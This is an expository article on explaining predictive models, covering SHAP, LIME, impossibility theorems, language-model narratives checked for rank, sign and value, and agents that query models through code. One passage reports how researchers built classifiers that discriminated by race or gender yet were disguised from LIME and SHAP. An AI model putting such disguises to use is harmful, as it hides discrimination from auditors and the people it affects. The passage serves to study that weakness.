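# Explaining predictive models with language-model agents

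## What do SHAP and similar methods say about a model, and what do they leave out?

A predictive model is a trained function that maps inputs, called features, to a score or a label. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and age and return a probability of default. The most accurate models often combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and a loan officer cannot work out from these why one applicant scored 0.7 and another 0.3. Explainable machine learning is the field that tries to supply the reason. A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all its inputs.

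Most explanations used in practice come from fixed methods, which follow the same calculation whatever the model or question. The best known are SHAP and LIME. Both are feature attribution methods, which give each feature a number representing its share in the prediction. Both need only query access, the ability to run the model on chosen inputs and see the outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists counterfactuals, example-based explanations and surrogate models alongside attribution as the common forms of explanation.

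A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that works in a loop. It picks an action such as running code, reads the result and decides what to do next. To explain a predictive model, the agent can form a hypothesis, write a test and report the outcome in words. Explaining the agent's own behavior is a separate research problem.

People judge any explanation by several properties that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing it sounds to a reader, whether or not it is true. Simulatability is how well someone who has only the explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode. An explanation that cites her low income is plausible but unfaithful, and anyone who relied on it would wrongly predict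 that the model would reject an equally poor applicant with a postcode it accepts.

Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. Suppose a hospital's model lowers its estimate of a pneumonia patient's risk of death when the patient has asthma. A faithful explanation would include this effect, and the hospital's records may show that asthmatic patients there did die less often. But if that was because doctors treated them sooner, asthma itself did not protect them.

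### How SHAP divides up a prediction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built SHAP on it in 2017. The players are now the features, and the winnings are the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. For a model $f$ with a set $N$ of $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ at input $x$ is

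$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

In the formula, $S$ is a group of features that does not include $j$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others take values from a set of background records. The bracket is the change in average output when $j$ joins the group. That change depends on which features joined earlier, so the formula averages over every possible group. The fraction weights each group by the probability that, if the features joined in random order, exactly the members of $S$ would come before $j$. With three features, the empty group and the group of both other features each have weight 1/3, and the two single-feature groups each have weight 1/6.

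The values always add up to the prediction minus the average. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets all four of the following conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists them: the shares add up to the whole; interchangeable players get equal shares; a player who never changes $v$ gets zero; and the shares for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each game.

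Calculating Shapley values exactly for $d$ features requires $2^d$ values of $v$, which becomes infeasible when $d$ exceeds about twenty. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore samples groups of features and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted regression. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

The four conditions don't specify $v$, so they don't define what it means for a feature to be absent. The common "interventional" version fills in absent features without regard to the ones that stay, while the "conditional" version fills them in from records that resemble $x$ on the features that stay. If a model uses income and ignores home value, and the two rise and fall together in the population, interventional SHAP gives home value no credit, but conditional SHAP gives it some because home value helps predict income. Patel (2026),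 in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, recalls an earlier name for this choice, "true to the model or true to the data".

Staying true to the model requires running it on combinations of feature values that never occur. *RelShap* (2026) tests the effect of this with two linked features, age and life stage. On every valid record the model's output depended on age alone, and a second term took effect only when the two features contradicted each other. As that term grew stronger, KernelSHAP moved more and more credit from age to life stage, although life stage never affected a prediction on valid data. Conditional SHAP was less sensitive but still ranked life stage first for a substantial fraction of records. In a narrow sense KernelSHAP was right, since the function does depend on life stage, but only for inputs that a user of the model will never encounter.

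### Other fixed methods

LIME fits a simple model around one input. The procedure generates random variations $x'$ of the input $x$, runs the predictive model $f$ on each, and finds the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x'}\pi_x(x')\,[f(x')-g(x')]^2+\Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(x')$ is large for variations close to $x$, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the number of features that $g$ uses. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) write KernelSHAP in the same form, with weights from game theory instead of LIME's rule-of-thumb distances. The results are still on different scales, because a LIME coefficient is a local slope and a Shapley value is one feature's share of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

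LIME fits a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single point. A global surrogate approximates the complicated model across the whole dataset. For example, one can train a small decision tree to reproduce the predictive model's outputs and then read the tree. The tree's usefulness depends on how closely its outputs match the model's.

Partial dependence is a global method that examines one feature at a time. The analyst sets the feature to a chosen value in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. Averaging can hide a feature's effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes/no features is on and 0 otherwise, and each feature is on half the time, independently of the other. The curve for either feature is flat at one half, even though flipping either one always changes the output.

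A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets a different outcome. For example, a loan would have been approved if the applicant's income had been 4,000 higher. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals, which are the closest inputs with a different label, from weak ones, which are any inputs with a different label. Practical tools use heuristic searches, so they don't guarantee a strong counterfactual. The paper also covers anchors, which are rules such as "income above 50,000 and no past default". An anchor's precision is the proportion of inputs matching the rule that have the same label as the original input.

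### Two models with the same attributions

A small example shows what information a Shapley value loses by averaging. Two yes/no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are independent, and each equals 1 half the time. Model A outputs $x_1 x_2$. Model B outputs $-0.5+0.75x_1+0.75x_2$.

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |

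Both models output 1 at (1,1), and both average 0.25. For model A, fixing $x_1=1$ first raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.25. Fixing it after $x_2=1$ raises the output from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. The two orders are equally likely, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is the mean of the two gains, 3/8. For model B, the gain is 3/8 in either order. By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets 3/8 in both models.

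So the SHAP tables for (1,1) are identical, including the average and the prediction. Yet in model A neither feature has any effect without the other, while in model B each contributes on its own. A reader can't tell from the table whether changing $x_1$ to 0 would remove the whole score or three quarters of it. One more query, at (0,1), is enough to find out, because model A outputs 0 there and model B outputs 0.25.

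The problem comes from stopping at one table, not from SHAP alone. Running SHAP again at (0,1) would also separate the models, and so would partial dependence, whose curve for $x_1$ rises by 0.5 in model A and by 0.75 in model B.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a case that is harder to excuse. Their model also has two yes/no features. When $x_1=1$, the output is 1 regardless of $x_2$. When $x_1=0$, the output is 1.5 if $x_2=1$ and −0.5 if $x_2=0$. At (1,1), $x_1$ alone determines the output, yet SHAP gives $x_1$ a value of zero and $x_2$ a value of 0.25. The arithmetic is correct. Fixing $x_1$ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and fixing it after $x_2$ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the result to a flaw in SHAP's choice of $v$ and propose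 a logic-based replacement. A defender of SHAP could reply that 0.25 is $x_2$'s correct share of the output's distance from the average, and that which feature guarantees the output is a separate question. That is fair, but many readers think SHAP values show which feature guarantees the output.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends such examples to a general result about every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some background. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes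 along a path from a reference input to $x$.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of the model near $x$, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. It assumes that the feature varies continuously around $x$ and that some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes a class of possible models rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near $x$ with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify. Under those assumptions every decision rule obeys

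$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, specificity the rate at which it correctly reports absence, and both refer to the worst case over the possible models. A coin flip does as well.

The proof turns on completeness. Because the numbers must add up to a difference from the average, they depend on how the model behaves far from $x$. One can therefore hold the model fixed near $x$, bend it elsewhere, and give the feature any attribution one likes. A positive value does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a clinical-trial analysis that drew exactly the latter inference, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having had no effect on the hazard ratio.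 (Models A and B illustrate the theorem without being an instance of it, since a yes/no feature has no interval to move in.)

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the failures allowed by their worst-case theorem also occur in practice, training ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For twenty test examples per dataset, they tried to infer from the attributions whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the correct answers by moving the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, a smoothed variant of them, and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably. Finding the correct answers for each feature took twenty variations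 of the input, while the SHAP estimates for the tabular data averaged over 500 feature subsets and 100 background samples.

Direct queries escape the theorem because it restricts only what someone can conclude from the attribution. A person who can run the model near $x$ is looking at the behaviour itself. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes. Suppose the question is whether the output ever departs from zero by at least $\varepsilon$ as the feature moves up to a distance $\delta$, and the output cannot change faster than a rate $L$. Then $n$ random queries never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with probability at least

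$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With a 1% effect, a 5% range and $L=1$, five queries are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries. Blind querying therefore doesn't solve the problem for a model with many interacting features. The guarantee also holds only for a question that somebody has stated in advance, and a fixed method has no step for choosing that question.

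The theorem's assumptions, as stated, exclude decision trees because their outputs move in jumps, but Günther and colleagues cover them. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs beyond what the prediction itself reveals. SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because for any table a user receives and any pattern of predictions on any finite random sample, some tree in the class fits both. SHAP becomes informative for trees of bounded depth, but the proof needs more sample points than the tree can have leaves, and a tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves. An Anchors rule with perfect precision is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it guarantees the label throughout a region.

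### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

Someone can also deliberately build a model to mislead these methods. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided purely on race, in data on criminal defendants and on crime in US communities, or purely on gender, in German credit data, and then disguised them from LIME and SHAP. LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every held-out case in both race datasets and for 91% of cases in the credit data. SHAP did so for 84% of cases in the defendant data, 100% in the communities data and 85% in the credit data. A more elaborate disguise worked less well against SHAP, keeping race out of first place in 67% to 71% of cases.

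The disguised models still discriminated on real records. Those designed to fool LIME reproduced the original decisions every time, and those designed to fool SHAP did so in 75% to 91% of cases. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because both rely on a model's behaviour on artificial inputs, which can differ from its behaviour on real ones. Direct queries have the same weakness if the analyst uses unrealistic inputs. In these cases, counting decisions on real records by race would have revealed the discrimination.

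### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees minded when explanations differed in their top features, or in the order or signs of those features, but did not much mind when only the raw numbers differed. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

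Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six attribution methods. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations on multiple records, meaning that the two methods ranked features in roughly opposite orders. For a text classifier, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top features in the same position. However, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Perhaps more worrying, in 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule to resolve conflicts between methods, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

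*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a milder disagreement between SHAP and LIME on credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently. The rank correlation was 0.43, which was not statistically significant with so few features. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this is not error, because methods with different reference points compute different quantities. In Model A, for example, each feature gets 3/8 at (1,1) against the background of random records, and 1/2 against the single reference input (0,0). Against (1,0), $x_1$ gets nothing and $x_2$ gets everything, since only $x_2$ has changed. Each answer is correct for its own comparison. Sarpong and Commey conclude that authors should report the value function and the reference along with the numbers, and they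 offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. This resolves the paradox mathematically, but it helps the loan officer less, who still has two tables for one question.

### The case for fixed methods

The impossibility theorems could be proved only because the Shapley value has an exact definition. The definition also lets us say when SHAP works. Günther and colleagues note that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's Shapley value equals its own function at $x$ minus that function's average. For a linear model, attribution recovers the behaviour completely.

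Fixed methods also take little compute. TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves, and the square of the depth, which is manageable for the tree ensembles common in banking and insurance. KernelSHAP is slower; Patel reports about 2.5 seconds per explanation for a 200-tree model with twelve features.

They are also repeatable, although KernelSHAP and LIME sample at random, so two runs on the same input differ unless the analyst fixes the random seed. Patel tested this on census data with a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP. Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age bracket, without changing the model. Depending on the brackets, the predicted class flipped for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94%, the class stayed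 the same but the SHAP value for age moved by more than random variation would explain. Part of that movement is legitimate, because the model received a different age. The feature rankings hardly changed, and the top three features stayed the same. SHAP therefore worked well here as a quick screen for which features matter most, but its exact values were much less reliable.

Anyone with the same model, background records, settings and seed can regenerate the same SHAP table and check it line by line. The table is also short and regular, so it is convenient to give to a language model that turns it into a narrative (an explanation in ordinary prose).

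## What can a language model explain without running any code?

A language model can write an explanation without interacting with the predictive model. Such a one-shot explainer receives prepared evidence and writes a single response. It has only that evidence and its background knowledge, so the kind of evidence matters a great deal. The evidence is usually a finished SHAP table. Some researchers have instead supplied a few of the predictive model's inputs and outputs and had the language model work out which features matter. Others have had the language model make the prediction itself and then explain it.

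### Writing up a SHAP table

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) sets out a method that later work reuses. The prompt contains a short description of SHAP and of the dataset, the predicted probability, and a table of the four features with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative. Each row also gives the feature's value in this case and its average in the training data. The language model must write about ten sentences that make clear the order of the four features and the direction of their effects, and suggest why each feature might have had that effect. In one example, where the predictive model estimates whether a football team will win a man-of-the-match award, the language model gives the probability as 55% and explains that the team's two goals raised it and its low number of attempts on goal lowered it.

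To check a narrative, a second language model reads the prose and records three things for each feature. The rank is its place in the order of importance, the sign is +1 or −1 according to whether it raised or lowered the score, and the value is the feature's own value, if the text gives a number. Ordinary code then compares these entries with the table. If $E$ is the set of features with an extracted entry, $x_j$ the entry for feature $j$ and $x_j^*$ the correct one, the accuracy for rank, sign or value is

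$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j\in E}\mathbf{1}[x_j=x_j^*].$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Swapping two neighbouring features counts as two rank errors, which halves the rank accuracy of a four-feature narrative.

Extraction leaves the numerical comparison to code. Having an LLM judge (a language model that scores text in place of a person) rate the whole narrative would be simpler, but *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites earlier work that found such judges weaker at verifying numbers than at judging broad qualities.

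Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the check with GPT-4o as the reader. They generated 60 faulty narratives by shuffling the SHAP values among the features, and the check flagged all 60. They also wrote 60 narratives by hand. The check flagged eight of these, and seven of the eight did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording, which leaves one false alarm among 53 correct narratives. The result is good, but shuffling four values tends to produce several errors at once, so it is weaker evidence that the check would catch a single subtle error.

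The language models of 2024 mostly copied the table correctly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large got at least 96% of signs and between 82% and 98% of ranks right. The human writers got about 97% of signs and 94% to 97% of ranks right. When the language models were given a minimal prompt instead of detailed instructions, their rank accuracy fell to between 64% and 80%.

In a second manipulation, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the features and flipped every sign, so that a table might imply that scoring five goals hurt a team's chances. The language models reported between 15% and 31% of signs in their original direction, compared with the roughly 4% expected if they had copied these tables as reliably as the genuine ones. In data on whether students pass a course, the sign they most often reversed was the one for past failures, where it is hard to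 think of a reason why more failures should help. The errors therefore lean towards common sense, which is a problem because a model's strange behaviour is often the reason somebody wanted an explanation.

If the errors follow expectations, they may also affect some groups of people more than others. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tests for this with the rank, sign and value check. Its predictive models never received protected attributes (traits such as sex or race), so any mention of one in a narrative must come from the language model.

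### Sending the errors back to the writer

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) turns the check into a revision loop. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The paper calls the loop's components agents, though each has one fixed job and none can run the predictive model.

1. The Narrator, a language model, receives the SHAP table and a draft narrative.
2. The Faithful Evaluator uses a language model to extract each feature's rank, sign and value from the draft. A simple rule compares them with the table and reports which entries are wrong, without giving the right ones.
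3. The Faithful Critic, an optional component, looks up the right entries and writes instructions for fixing the errors. One version is plain code, and another adds a language model to condense the instructions.
4. The Narrator revises the draft, and the loop repeats until the Evaluator finds no errors or the rounds run out.

One faulty draft explaining a prediction about a student's exam made three mistakes. It gave the frequency of going out as 5 when the table had 4, described weekend drinking as helping the student when its SHAP value was negative, and swapped the order of importance of going out and past failures. The Evaluator caught all three, and the Critic told the Narrator to correct the frequency to 4, describe the effect of drinking as negative, and put the sentences on going out and past failures in the right order.

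The experiment covered 100 predictions, 20 from each of five datasets: student exams, football awards, German credit, diabetes and stroke. The predictive model was always a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. He and Martens used an older language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write four sets of drafts, then chose the worst set to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both Narrator and Evaluator, and no Critic, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Rank accuracy rose from 0.905 to 0.990, sign accuracy from 0.958 to 1.000, and value accuracy from 0.990 to 0.998.

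The next table gives the number of narratives, out of 100, that the Evaluator still flagged after two revisions. The Coherence Agent in the last two columns is another language model that suggests how to make the prose flow better.

| Language model | No Critic | Critic with language model | Critic in code | Critic with language model, plus Coherence Agent | Critic in code, plus Coherence Agent |
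|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 35 |

Claude and GPT-5 could repair a narrative when told only that some entry was wrong, presumably because the SHAP table was still in their prompt. The other three models needed the Critic. When DeepSeek was used without the Critic, 10 of the 14 failures were due to vague feedback.

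The Coherence Agent made some narratives worse. In one credit narrative, it proposed moving a negative factor after all the positive ones, which made the text smoother but broke the order of importance. It also sometimes suggested changing a feature's direction to match common sense. These suggestions show the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness, which were each handled by a separate component.

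Many of the remaining errors came from the Evaluator misreading the narratives. A draft might call one feature's effect "slight" and the next "minor", and even a careful reader couldn't tell which ranks higher. When He and Martens allowed up to ten rounds with the coded Critic, the five language models finished with a total of 27 flagged narratives, 23 of which the Evaluator had misread. When all five models read each narrative and voted, Claude's count without a Critic fell from three to one, but DeepSeek's count with the language-model Critic rose from five to nine, because DeepSeek was the best reader and the others outvoted it. Longer explanations were also harder. Under the coded Critic, final rank accuracy ranged from 0.93 to 0.98 with four features and from 0.80 to 0.97 with eight.

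The drop from 30 to 3 warrants some caution. The Evaluator that scored the final narratives had also provided the feedback that guided the revisions. He and Martens checked by hand the narratives it still flagged, but not the far more numerous ones it passed. For those they relied on the 2024 test, which used a different language model as the reader. They also counted a feature value as correct if the text gave no number, so "many absences" could never be marked wrong.

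### What a perfect score leaves open

If every rank, sign and value is extracted from the narrative without error and matches the SHAP table, the narrative agrees with the table. Whether it also agrees with the predictive model depends on whether the table is faithful to that model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues explicitly assume that it is, as do He and Martens.

Models A and B, the two small models with identical SHAP tables, show why this assumption matters. The narrative "the two features contributed equally, and both raised the score" would get full marks for both. If it also said "without the first feature, the score would fall by three quarters", it would be true of model B but false of model A, whose features matter only together. The check would still give it full marks for both models, because it examines only ranks, signs and values.

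Real narratives contain many such additions, because the prompt requires a reason for every feature. In one student narrative, perfect attendance had counted against the student, and the Coherence Agent suggested saying that the model associates zero absences with "other unmeasured risk factors". This is a claim about how the random forest works, but nothing in a SHAP table supports it and no component of the loop tested it. It would still pass the check as long as the sign for absences was right.

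Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to grade the reasons automatically by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sentence is to a language model. When they rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But it didn't rise consistently in narratives written from the flipped tables, probably because the language models had made the backwards claims sound sensible. He and Martens got uninformative results from the same measure and dropped it. Even a perfect measure of plausibility would not have shown whether a reason was true of the predictive model.

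### Working out the important features from examples

In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) generated 10,000 slightly altered copies of each input and ran the predictive model on them. They put 16 of the results into a prompt, without a SHAP table for the input, and asked a language model to list the most important features in order. They replaced the feature names with letters so the language model could not use what it knew about income or crime.

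| A | B | C | D | E | F | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.192 | 0.240 | 0.118 | 1.007 | 0.091 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.298 | 0.256 | 0.128 | 1.091 | −0.261 | 0.168 | 0 |
| 0.526 | −0.298 | −0.123 | 1.078 | −0.141 | −0.110 | 1 |

The sample answer ranks B first. B drops sharply in the row where the output changes, while D hardly changes. But A, C and F also change in that row, so these rows alone aren't enough to separate the effects of A, B, C and F. More rows help. The language model's task is roughly the same as LIME's, but it has to estimate the effects by reading the rows instead of fitting a regression.

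Kroeger and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 to rank the features behind a model's predictions on five tabular datasets and three sets of text reviews. For logistic regression, whose coefficients give each feature's weight, they compared the rankings with the coefficients. For neural networks, they added random noise to the top-ranked features and, separately, to the low-ranked ones, and measured how far the prediction moved each time. Unlike the narrative check, the noise test evaluates the ranking on the predictive model itself. The language models did about as well as LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods. On the tabular data, step-by-step instructions for rating each feature gave higher and more consistent scores than a general request to think. In another version of the prompt, each example included a ranking from an existing explanation method, and the language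 models learned to imitate six such methods.

The output was still only a ranking of features. Matching SHAP here means naming mostly the same features, which doesn't show whether they act separately or only together. The approach also assumes that the predictive model is nearly linear around the input. The experimenters chose the 16 examples, favouring those where the predictive model was most confident, so a reader who noticed that features A and B always changed together could not request a row where only A changed.

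Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, object that tests with lettered features reveal little about real decisions. They tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on named features from 39,239 loans. When the prompt included the correct feature ranking, the language models almost always reproduced the right set of top features. When they had to infer the ranking, agreement with the correct one was generally low. Worked examples improved agreement for logistic regression but not consistently for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees in which features can interact. Geng and colleagues conclude that banks should use language models to write up attributions, not to replace them.

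These loans had 24 features, which may be part of the problem. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled examples and asked it to label new rows in a single pass, without tools. They then mixed the original columns into varying numbers of new ones, which changed the table's width but roughly preserved its information. As columns were added, all eight standard classifiers held steady or improved, while Claude's accuracy fell. From about 16 columns on, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common label. Predicting labels is a different task from ranking features, but both require the language model to combine many columns of numbers without running code.

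### When the language model makes the prediction itself

Garnelo and Czarnecki also had Claude explain its own predictions. Because the language model is also the predictive model here, its explanations might draw on information about how it made the predictions. They used 20 artificial tasks with two features each, where the labelled points formed shapes such as circles, spirals or a checkerboard. Claude saw 60 labelled points, labelled new ones, and stated the rule it had used. The researchers then drew the boundary that the stated rule implied.

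In 6 of the 20 tasks, both the predictions and the stated rule matched the pattern in the data. In 4 tasks the predictions largely matched but the rule did not, and in the other 10 neither did. The rule therefore failed to match the data in 14 tasks, but it was not necessarily unfaithful in all of them. In the 10 tasks where the predictions were also wrong, the rule could still accurately describe how the model made them. The 4 tasks with good predictions and a wrong rule are clearer evidence of unfaithfulness, because the stated rule can't have produced those labels.

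On these two-feature tasks, Claude's labels agreed 91% of the time with a method that copies the label of the nearest known point. This suggests that "it resembles its neighbours" might have been a better explanation, and often a fairly accurate one. That explanation fails on tables with more features, where even the best match among 252 configurations of standard classifiers agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions.

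*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' self-explanations with their actual behaviour when predicting company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of finance workers' licences. The researchers used four small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model estimated a probability for every record, and the researchers computed SHAP values for 250 records per dataset. They classed a feature's effect as positive or negative according to the sign of the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, or as neutral if the correlation was within 0.1 of zero. Separately, they asked each language model to name the effect of each feature.

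Average agreement ranged from 25% for Qwen to 57% for Gemma; random answers would score 33%. Asking for a short justification helped a little. On bankruptcy, both Qwen and Mistral described the effect of their most influential feature as positive when it was strongly negative. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models respond to words in the feature names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", and suggest hiding the names.

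The wording of the question weakens this result as evidence about self-knowledge. The researchers asked what impact the feature would have "on the classification task", not on the language model's own estimates. A model could therefore give a sensible answer about bankruptcy in general and still score badly. The predictions were also poor, sometimes worse than chance, and each comparison covered only 12 to 20 features.

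*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) found closer agreement, though it examined only two features this way. It tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on loan repayment. All three models gave the right direction for the effect of the loan's risk grade. They also answered that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, but Gemma's SHAP values showed the opposite effect at high ratios.

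The same study included LightGBM, a conventional tree ensemble trained on the loans. Higher interest rates raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM, whereas in all three language models they lowered it, as most people would expect. A language model that explained LightGBM from general knowledge would probably get the direction of this effect wrong, and its explanation would sound more plausible than the correct one.

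### The case against narratives

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, want explanations of tabular predictions to rely more on prototypes, which are typical examples or combinations of feature values. They caution against narratives from language models, arguing from earlier studies that these often justify a prediction with reasons that have no basis in the predictive model, and that language models import correlations from their training text. They add that language models lose information about magnitude because they process numbers as fragments of text, and that rearranging a table can change their reasoning. Readers then trust the fluent prose and believe they understand the model.

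Much of this fits the evidence from cases where the language model has to infer the reasons itself, but the point about magnitudes is less well supported. When Garnelo and Czarnecki rounded the numbers in their tables to one, four or eight decimal places, Claude's accuracy didn't change. Claude could also find and copy one column among as many as 60. Claude, at least, seems to have trouble combining columns rather than reading numbers.

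Karolczak and Stefanowski's objection is too sweeping when applied to narratives written from a SHAP table. A program can usually find a wrong rank, sign or value in such a narrative, and a good language model can usually fix it, as He and Martens showed. Karolczak and Stefanowski are right about the reasons attached to each feature, which extraction records but cannot verify. One could forbid these reasons, but a narrative without them adds little to the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked for them because they wanted more than a summary of the table.

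## How does an agent investigate a model by writing and running code?

Testing a reason given in a narrative, such as a student's zero absences, requires running the predictive model, for instance with a different number of absences and the other features held fixed. An agent can do this, unlike a one-shot explainer, because it works in a programming environment where it can call the model and see each result before choosing the next step.

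### The loop

The details vary between agents, but most investigations follow roughly these steps. At each step, the agent makes a choice that is predetermined in a fixed method.

1. Inspect the access available. The agent looks at what it has, perhaps a scoring function, some records and the model file, and decides what to use. KernelSHAP always uses a scoring function and a set of background records.
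2. State rival hypotheses. The agent decides what might be true of the model, for example that debt raises the score for everyone, or only for people new to their jobs. LIME always fits a linear model near the input. SHAP produces one number per feature whatever the model does.
3. Choose inputs on which the hypotheses disagree. LIME and KernelSHAP sample their inputs by a rule that takes no account of the user's question.
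4. Write and run code. The agent decides what to calculate, which may be a single query, a curve or a SHAP table. In a fixed method the formula is the calculation.
5. Revise. The agent drops hypotheses that the results contradict and can add new ones. A fixed method has no such step, so a surprising model gets the same treatment as an ordinary one.
6. Stop, or go back to step 2. The agent judges when the evidence is good enough. A fixed method stops when it has finished its preset calculation.
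7. Report. The agent picks the form of the answer, such as a threshold, a rule with an exception, or two hypotheses that it could not separate. SHAP returns a table.

Much depends on which input the agent chooses in step 3. The outputs of models A and B, which have identical SHAP tables, are equal at (1,1) but differ by 0.25 at (0,1) and by 0.5 at (0,0). To distinguish two rival hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$, a natural choice is the input $x$ that makes $|h_1(x)-h_2(x)|$ largest, here (0,0). With many hypotheses, a good query eliminates about half of them, since $n$ such queries can reduce $2^n$ hypotheses to one.

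*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) reduces the loop to three actions. A language model first receives randomly chosen inputs to a hidden function and their outputs. In each later round, it can query a new input, submit an input with a predicted output and learn whether the prediction is right, or stop and state its hypothesis. Testing a prediction never yields more information than querying the input, which returns the output itself, but it makes the language model commit to a prediction.

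Choosing good inputs takes some skill. In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models try to reconstruct game-playing programs from their behaviour in games such as poker and BattleSnake. Letting the language models design their own tests, instead of only giving them recorded play, improved the reconstruction in 16 of 20 pairings of language model and game. Most of the benefit went to the stronger language models.

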